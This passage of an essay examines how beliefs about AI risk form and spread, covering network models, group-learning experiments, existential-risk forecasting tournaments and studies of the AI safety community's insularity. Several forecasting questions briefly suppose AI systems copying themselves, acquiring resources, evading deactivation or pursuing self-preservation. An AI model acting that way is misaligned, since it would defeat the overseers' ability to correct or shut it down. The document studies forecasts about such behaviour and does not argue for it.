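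4. The failed search bears on the theory only through the number of rivals, and how hard rivals are to find does not depend on how many there are.

A failed search for rival theories then makes it more probable that few exist, which makes it more probable that the theory is right. Someone already certain that there are infinitely many rivals would learn nothing from the failure.

The proof shows that the probability goes up but not by how much, and the main criticism is that the increase may be tiny. A search can fail because there is nothing to find, because the problem is hard, or because the searchers lack imagination. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors accepted.

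The increase also depends on how differently the searchers think. Suppose a theory is as likely to have a rival as not. It has an 80% chance of being right without a rival and a 40% chance with one, so its probability of being right starts at 60%. If a rival exists, each of ten searchers has a 30% chance of finding it. The table shows what to conclude if all ten find nothing.

| The ten searchers | Chance that all miss a real rival | Probability that there is no rival | Probability that the theory is right |
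|---|---|---|---|
| Search independently | 3% | 97% | 79% |
| Share a blind spot that covers half of all possible rivals | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Think exactly alike | 70% | 59% | 64% |

With the shared blind spot, even a million searchers would raise the probability that the theory is right to only 67%. The physicist Daniele Oriti argued in 2019 that scientists need competing theories most when experiments are scarce.

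Someone who believes in AI risk might argue in this way that nobody has found a convincing account of how very capable AI agents would turn out safe. But if most of those who have looked learned to think about AI from the same essays, they may share a blind spot. A more basic problem is that critics believe they have found such accounts, so whether the search has failed depends on who judges the results. A close community's rejection of every proposed alternative may reflect its own standards. Sceptics can likewise argue that nobody has found a convincing account of how the catastrophe would happen, but their failed search is also weak evidence if they think alike or hardly looked.

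### What close links do to arguments

Arguments travel faster when people are closely linked. In NormAN, groups moved towards their final view sooner in a complete network than in a "small-world" network, where people have few contacts but short chains of acquaintance connect everybody. Credences also ended up more scattered in the small-world network when people shared only their best arguments. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulations, news of the changed evidence spread fastest in a complete network and in a wheel with a well-informed agent at the centre. It spread more slowly between two close-knit groups joined by only a few links, and agents in a ring were still changing their minds when the simulations ended.

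But even in a close network, people hear only the arguments that others choose to share. Suppose three people all know the same argument for AI risk, which multiplies the odds by 4, and each has also privately thought of a different objection that halves them. Starting from even odds, each is at 0.67. Under NormAN's best-argument rule, all three keep repeating the argument they already share and never mention their objections. They agree fully and form a complete network, although together they know enough to lower their credence to 0.33. Three sceptics who share one good objection could likewise never mention their doubts about their own view. More links would not help either group. But if someone asked each of the three believers for an objection, they would hear all three, and their credence would fall to 0.33 without any new evidence about AI.

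## Laboratory experiments on groups with and without feedback

The models so far all make assumptions about how people respond to one another's results, opinions or arguments. Experimenters can test these assumptions by linking volunteers through a computer network and giving them a problem to solve. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) ran the experiments most relevant to the question of missing feedback. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, they varied how much people learned about their own and others' accuracy.

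### Choosing whom to follow

Groups of 12 paid online workers each estimated the correlation in 20 scatter plots, one per round. In each round everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some plots were much easier to read. Nobody knew who had the clear plots, and the researchers reassigned them halfway through. People first guessed alone, then saw the guesses of up to three others and could revise their own.

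The first experiment had 719 participants, who saw everyone's scores after each round. Some groups had a fixed network, while in others people chose whom to follow next. Being able to choose lowered the average person's error by 17% overall, and by 36% in rounds 6–10 and 16–20, when people had had time to work out who was reliable.

In the second experiment, with 702 people, members of every connected group could choose whom to follow, but the groups received different feedback. The table shows errors for the same later rounds and compares each with the row above.

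| Feedback after each round | Correlation between accuracy and number of followers | Individual error | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | | |
| Own score only | 0.3 | 21% lower | 29% lower |
| Everyone's scores | 0.62 | 32% lower | 29% lower |

The two steps in the last column imply that groups with full feedback had about half the error of groups with none. Without feedback, people were only slightly more likely to follow accurate members than inaccurate ones. A correlation of 0.2 means accuracy accounts for about 4% of the variation in popularity, compared with 38% for a correlation of 0.62. The groups without feedback did not improve over time, while the others did.

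Even so, connected groups in every condition, including those without feedback, were on average more accurate than the same number of people working alone. Almaatouq and colleagues think confidence is part of the reason. People held on to their first guess more firmly when it was accurate, so accurate guesses kept more of their influence on the group. Someone who felt sure of an answer could also infer that a neighbour who disagreed was unreliable, and stop following that neighbour.

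This substitute for feedback works only if more confident people tend to be more accurate. Someone looking at a scatter plot can see whether the dots form a clear pattern. It is much less obvious that people can judge the quality of their evidence about an AI catastrophe. If they can't, people who drop contacts over disagreements will simply end up among those who agree with them.

There may be other ways to reorganize a group without feedback. In an online experiment, Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, used algorithms to change who talked to whom. These changes could make the group's estimates more accurate even though the algorithms had no access to the right answer. The benefit depended on how the first estimates were distributed.

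*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022) reports an evacuation game in which a disaster may or may not strike. Players rearranged their links between rounds, and by the fourth round they coped better with disasters. The researcher then placed 567 newcomers in copies of the fourth-round networks. The newcomers did worse than the players who had built those networks and no better than beginners in the original networks, although the copies were denser and had the best-informed player at the centre. The experienced players may have learned whom to trust or just become better at the game. Either way, they learned from repeated rounds, which a community facing a single existential catastrophe does not get.

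### Tasks with payoffs

No published experiment appears to test the Zollman effect directly, by giving groups of people the doctors' problem and comparing the accuracy of sparse and dense networks. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) gave groups a bandit task, but they varied group size and task uncertainty, not the shape of the network.

A direct test would need about 2,400 people, split into about 200 groups of six for each of two networks. That would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, the gap between the worst and best six-agent networks in Zollman's simulations (roughly 80% against 90%). Most settings of the model produce a smaller difference or none.

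The nearest substitutes are landscape tasks. In Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for the most valuable spot. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw her own payoff and the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Earlier simulations had suggested that networks that spread information slowly would do better when the map had many misleading local peaks. In 256 runs with people, the faster networks did better even on such maps. Zollman lists this study among those in which limiting information sometimes helps, but Mason and Watts report the reverse.

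He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, recount Mason and Watts's explanation that people copied their neighbours only partly and inexactly, so groups kept exploring even when information spread quickly. The result also provides little evidence about density, because everyone had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks. The networks differed only in the average number of steps between two people, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.9.

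Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, got the opposite result in 16 data science competitions. Teams of 10 or 20 worked on statistical modelling problems, and teams on slower networks consistently found better solutions than fully connected teams. People took up another person's solution only if it was better than their own, so a fully connected team could move to an early leading solution all at once, without the inexact copying that kept Mason and Watts's groups exploring. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, support this reading with simulations that produced both kinds of result, depending on how agents learned from one another.

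In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers for points and found that the best network depended on how much exploration the problem needed. The best network also depends on how success is measured. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which groups that never communicated were more likely to contain someone with the best solution, but had poor average scores because nobody could copy it. Groups in constant contact had better averages but found the best solution less often. Groups that communicated intermittently got much of both benefits.

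He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's task with groups of 16 AI agents, all running on the same language model. By default, the agents started at the centre of the map, and faster networks gave no significant advantage. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to start at random, agents in faster networks earned more. Adding the sentence raised earnings by more than three times the difference between faster and slower networks, so for these agents, starting in different places mattered more than who was linked to whom.

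All these groups saw a payoff after every attempt. Their findings could apply to research with quick, visible results, such as a search for training methods that make AI systems misbehave less often in a test. They are much less useful for judging whether the test reliably predicts catastrophe.

### Exchanging estimates

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who answered factual questions about Switzerland in groups of 12. They answered each question five times without learning the right answer, and in some groups the members saw one another's estimates between attempts. In those groups, the estimates moved closer together but did not become more accurate as a whole, and the students grew more confident.

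Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 140 when the true value is 100, and after talking they guess 108, 110 and 112. Their average is 110 both times, but the true value now lies outside the range of their guesses. An outsider who takes a narrow range as a sign of precision will be more misled after the discussion than before. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, likewise warn that people can see themselves agreeing on a value that is far from the truth.

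Each of these three people has nevertheless moved closer to the truth or stayed where she was, so reports that discussion improves individual accuracy should be read with care. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), groups of six judged proportions on a 100-point scale. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw one another's answers, then to 9.8 after another exchange. Individual errors can fall like this just because extreme guesses move towards the middle.

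Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that the group average can also improve without feedback. They put 1,360 people in groups of 40 and had them revise numerical estimates. In groups where everyone had four neighbours, the average became more accurate because people with better first guesses changed them less. In groups with one central person, the average moved towards that person's first guess. Zollman counts this as support for the pooling model, which predicts that well-connected people will have too much influence.

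Central influence does not always make a group less accurate. Suppose five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400, and the truth is 30. Their average is 100, so the group would be more accurate if it adopted any of the four lower guesses instead. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of a centralized network depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The task may also matter. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence*, had 1,620 people work on a murder mystery in seven kinds of network. Centralization helped when links ran both ways, but not in networks with a core and one-way links, a structure that often forms online.

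### A sparser network that did better without payoffs

Under linear pooling, a complete network should be among the most accurate. *The kind of group you want to belong to* (Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, 2015) compared a complete network with a small-world network in two experiments in which people exchanged answers, and the small-world network did better. Zollman notes that in one of the experiments, both the individuals and the group as a whole were more accurate in the small-world network.

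Jönsson and colleagues analyse the result with an equation that holds for any set of numerical answers:

squared error of the average = average squared individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. For the first guesses of 80, 110 and 140, the average squared error of the individuals is 700 and the diversity is 600. The difference is 100, the square of the group's error of 10. A network helps the group if it reduces the average squared error of individuals by more than it reduces diversity. But the equation is true of every network, so it cannot explain why the small-world network helped and the complete network did not.

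Stubbornness among accurate people, which helped Becker and colleagues' groups, is not enough to explain it either. Suppose each person gives a fixed weight *a* to her own last answer and divides the rest equally among her neighbours. Her long-run influence is then proportional to 1/(1 − *a*) in both a ring and a complete network, so someone with *a* = 0.8 has four times the influence of someone with *a* = 0.2. If she is accurate, her stubbornness improves the consensus equally in both networks.

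The explanation probably involves something that varies with how many people someone hears from. A person who is right may hold out against two neighbours who disagree but give in to ten. People may also lean towards the most common answer instead of the average, as they do in the model in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (2026). In a complete network, everybody sees the same answers and may adopt the most common one at once, whereas in a sparser network different neighbourhoods can favour different answers for a while.

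The results of Jönsson and colleagues therefore support a critic of the AI safety community better than the bandit model does, because their groups did not depend on payoffs. Other experiments without payoffs had different results. In *Collective Intelligence*, Pérez, Zamora and Eguíluz (2016) gave people partial information in a guessing game and found no significant difference between regular and random networks. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) found that a complete network did best.

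Agranov, Gillen and Persitz had groups of 18 students guess which of two colours a computer had picked. Each student got one private hint, which was right 70% of the time, and then repeatedly saw her neighbours' guesses until nobody had changed an answer for three rounds. In the 2025 version of the paper, 833 students played 410 games on seven networks, and a correct guess paid $20 and a wrong one $5. A majority of the 18 hints would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so groups in a complete network, where everyone sees everyone else's guesses, should almost always have found the answer. They did worse because people whose hint was in the minority tended to stick with it.

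The difference from Jönsson and colleagues' result may come from the evidence. The students' hints were independent by design, and more than 92% of first guesses matched the hints. Someone who saw everyone's first guess therefore saw nearly all the evidence, and more links brought more evidence. In the AI safety community, an additional opinion may be based on an essay that everyone has already read, and so add little evidence.

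Networks in which one person saw everybody's guesses did surprisingly badly, even when most hints were right. The central person often trusted her own hint over 17 other people's guesses, and the others often declined to copy her. Agranov and colleagues then ran one such network again without giving the central person a hint, and told everyone she had none. This removed more than 70% of the errors that central people had made when their own hint was in the minority, and the others copied them more often.

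### Copying and counting twice

In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had 72 students play the marble game in groups of six, with two urns in place of the bag. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. The students were paid for correct answers but learned which urn was correct only after everyone had announced a guess.

In later experiments, which Zollman reviews, some people followed their own evidence where the theory predicts copying, which gave useful information to everyone after them. But people also failed to realize that announcements late in a cascade carry almost no information. When researchers gave someone evidence that should in theory have ended a cascade, the cascade sometimes continued. A published objection to any popular view about AI might therefore have less effect than the theory predicts.

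Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) tested double counting without a network. Their participants estimated an unknown number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same signal. Suppose the independent signals are 100, 20, 40 and 60, and the last three sources each report the average of their own signal and the first. The participant sees 100, 60, 70 and 80. If she averages these reports, she gets 77.5, but she can use simple arithmetic to recover the original signals, which average 55. Many participants made the mistake of averaging the reports, although most could do the arithmetic. Drawing their attention to the independent signals greatly reduced the error.

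Participants in this experiment knew exactly how the sources overlapped, but colleagues who discuss AI usually do not know this about their own sources. Still, the success of the prompt suggests that asking people where they got their opinions could help.

How people combine opinions also varies between populations. In experiments by Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2020) on networks of seven people, which Agranov and colleagues summarize, about 10% of participants in Indian villages reasoned in a Bayesian way, compared with about 50% of Mexican university students. Most of the others followed the majority around them. AI researchers may differ from both groups.

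### Questions with known answers

Experimenters can measure accuracy only if they know the answers, so these experiments use settled questions. In Almaatouq and colleagues' experiments, the groups without feedback still saw informative plots. Their results show how people perform without feedback, but not how they perform when the evidence is poor or when most of them misread it in the same way.

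*Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* (2026) uses a task with no correct answer. Participants read an account of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, described it with hashtags and then interacted in networks of 20, 50 or 100 people. This design can show how people come to describe an event in the same way, but it does not measure whether they are right.

The sessions are also short. Those run by Agranov and colleagues lasted about 90 minutes, long enough for a few rounds of copying but too short for people to choose a career, make friends through it or build a reputation on a belief. Participants are mostly strangers who lose a few dollars if they are wrong and nothing if they change their minds. Almaatouq and colleagues caution that even small changes in incentives, framing or participants' identities could alter the outcome.

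In a variation on the cascade game, Angela Hung and Charles Plott (2001) paid some people for their own correct answers, some when the majority of their group was right, and some for giving the same answer as others. Zollman reports that people behaved differently under the different rewards. A member of a close community may have all three incentives at once. No experimenter has measured the relative strength of these incentives among people who worry about AI or among those who dismiss the worry, though the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did recruit people who already held such views.

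## Forecasting studies of people who disagree about AI risk

Forecasting researchers have spent months working with people who already disagreed about AI risk. These studies record how much each side changed its views and what prompted the changes, but they cannot settle the dispute because nobody can yet check who is right about the year 2100.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were "superforecasters", who had excellent records on questions about the near future, and the others were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them within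 groups of superforecasters or groups of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate, after which everyone submitted new forecasts.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy is little use when a question won't be resolved until 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper behind the tournament's design, therefore recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. This gives them feedback much sooner, but only on how well they predict opinions. If most participants share a mistake, a forecaster who shares it will score well.

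In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation when results are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

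Both observations have more innocent explanations. We would expect people who fear systems that do not exist yet to make extreme forecasts only about the long run. Someone who finds an argument convincing also has some reason to expect that others will too.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for AI risk. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They reported the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

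In the tournament, all 11 sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. The table shows their forecasts of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least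 a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median concerned participant's odds were about 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. So even this small convergence came partly from the news. Without a comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the debates, nobody can say how much the debates contributed.

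Both sides could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain much of their disagreement. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right.

The two sides agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers, and much of their dispute was about speed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, and the concerned saw a 40% chance. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to displace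 humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it by 2045.

### How much one question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know what evidence could narrow the gap before 2100. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's minds. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person's forecasts implied a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

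A crux is valuable to someone if she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty for a credence p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is 0.5. The value of a question to a forecaster is H at her present credence minus the average H she expects to have once she knows the answer.

In one of the study's examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI system will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If one does, her credence in catastrophe will rise to 28%, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty is now 0.217. It would be 0.258 after a yes and 0.189 after a no, which averages 0.213 when weighted by the chance of each answer. The answer would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0045 on average, or 2%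 of the reduction she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. By this measure, the best question for the median concerned participant was worth about 5% of knowing the outcome, and the best one for the median sceptic about 10%.

A second measure is how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people, such as a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the study calls Blake and Yael. The question that scored highest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory.

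| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Between them, they put the chance of a yes at about 22%. Their views would move further apart after a yes and closer together after a no, with the gap shrinking on average by about one point, or 5%. Most of that expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if the answer is no.

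These values are small partly because of arithmetic. Someone with a credence of 0.1% cannot consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because her present credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences she might have later.

### Demonstrations, theories and peers

If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's credence would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%. Some on the concerned side said the finding would mean less time to prepare. Others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities so early, and one could not tell how the two considerations balanced out. Unlike the doctors in the bandit model, these people did not agree on a likelihood ratio, even within the same camp and after weeks of debate.

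The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous abilities in practice. If most people who had thought carefully about aligning AI with human goals came to accept a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. But demonstrations also had to be impressive, and the median member of each group saw no value in learning whether four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation. One concerned participant thought this would be too easy to show, and one sceptic had already reviewed such a paper.

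Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would move to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI, and to 0.02% otherwise. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved theirs. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers' views, while the concerned side would learn a little from the superforecasters' views.

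Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence has appeared, though some may simply defer to their peers. Treating it as a sign of evidence makes sense only if the peer knows something the person doesn't. If both have read the same METR report, someone who updates on the report and again on her peer's reaction to it may count the same evidence twice. And if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group may keep its view even though each member has privately begun to doubt it, as in a cascade.

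### Can near-term questions stand in for the missing outcome?

People who cannot observe a catastrophe can still find out who predicts short-term AI developments well. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
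|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on how fast similar language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than one surprising result, which would favour the experts by only two or three to one.

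Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect rapid change would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

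Forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. But a real connection would have been hard to detect, because the groups differed little in accuracy and few of the questions concerned AI. Nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to judge which side is more credible.

More recent forecasts also mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel on AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths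 problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which AI agents had found. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on growth and employment. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the general pattern.

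Forecasters learn from this kind of feedback. Todd identified two errors, gave more weight to the faster recent trend and made better forecasts afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts of test scores, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

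Faster progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. It hardly affects their other arguments, such as that killing everyone is very hard, or that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to.

A near-term question can serve as substitute feedback only if the two sides expect different answers and agree on what an answer would imply about the risk. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. If those results meet the question's exact terms, the sceptics made the better forecast. But by their own 2023 estimates, the two sides would still be far apart after a yes, with the median sceptic putting the risk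 at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### An hour with newcomers

People without settled views change their minds much more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the five alignment researchers in the question about peers, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

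Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

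This is roughly what NormAN predicts, since its agents change their beliefs only when they hear new arguments. But experts may also be less willing to change their minds, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more than half already put the risk at 40% or higher. The surveys also cannot show whether the change lasted.

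The people who became more worried all heard the same talk, so an outsider should not count each of them as independent evidence. Newcomers changed their views more in an hour than the median sceptic did in 80 hours of study and debate. The first arguments people hear may therefore have a lasting influence on which side they join, which would make it important to know who presents them.

### Which models fit

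Under linear pooling, people who keep listening to each other eventually agree. If the two sides of the adversarial collaboration had given each other's medians equal weight, both would have reached about 12.5%. A single step of pooling would produce the actual medians if the sceptics gave the other side less than 0.1% of the weight and the concerned gave the sceptics 20%. If they averaged log-odds instead of probabilities, these weights would be about 3% and 5%. At that rate, the gap in log-odds would halve in about 15 months of continuous debate, which a follow-up with the same people could test. Pooling can also produce permanent disagreement if people always keep some fixed weight on their first opinion, but this assumes the stubbornness that needs explaining.

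A Bayesian model with shared evidence also fails to explain the participants' disagreement unless people start from different assumptions. The agreement theorems require a common prior, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes as a problematic assumption in practice. The first version of NormAN predicts that two people who know the same arguments will have the same credence. The participants knew most of each other's arguments, but their credences remained far apart.

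Differences in how people weigh evidence would explain this, and the study found such differences directly in the answers about METR. These differences seem to come from broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. But motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much it contributed.

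One reader of the institute's announcement argued that if the case for concern about AI cannot persuade intelligent people with good predictive records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. This objection has some merit, especially as the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. However, they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and they have since underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

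The adversarial collaboration also bears on the complaint that the AI safety community is insular. For eight weeks it gave 11 worried people regular contact with well-informed sceptics, and their median risk estimate fell by only five percentage points, partly because of the news. Insularity may have helped form their belief, but a modest amount of outside contact did not undo it. The contact changed the sceptics' views just as little. The study had 22 participants, whom the organizers picked because they disagreed strongly and communicated well, so it provides little evidence about people with moderate views or about whole communities.

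This standstill also occurs on questions where feedback is available. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey of 29 scholars from 13 completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Although these scholars could run studies together and look at the results, they rarely abandoned their original theories. Some people in the AI dispute would probably not change sides even if they could see more decisive evidence.

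## Surveys and network maps of the AI safety community

For the argument against AI-risk believers to hold, they must be a close group who agree, and they must also share sources, copy one another, or hold a belief that stops the research that could correct it. Researchers have studied the AI safety community's institutions, joint papers and opinions, but they have collected very little data on how its members formed their beliefs.

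### Forums, funders and friends

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues asked what social, intellectual and organizational practices keep the community going. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their study qualitatively describes four sites: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

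They claim that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their opening scenario, which they say approximates a real career path, shows how this could work. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence* and finds the community's forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student's friends, career advice and evidence about AI risk all come from the same community.

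If many members followed this path, their opinions would share early sources, but Ahmed and colleagues did not count how many did. They also did not study parallel communities, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums of money into a community that Ahmed already considered tight-knit.

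The study drew mixed replies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adopts the study's account of the culture behind much AI safety research and policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, also quotes the study, but thinks the community is too varied to dismiss as insular. Its members come from many countries and professions, and some build AI for a living and would lose money under strict regulation. People who believe something against their own interest deserve somewhat more trust, but variety of country and profession is weaker evidence of independence. Frazier traces the community's international reach partly to the worldwide chapters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, so a lawyer in London and a programmer in Tokyo may have learned the same argument from it.

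Transformer's article on insularity gives the most detailed account of the links between members of the community. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. One researcher who was hiring said it was much easier to take on an acquaintance than a stranger, whom he would have to vet. Some members publish first on the forum LessWrong, and they must earn the trust of existing members to join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

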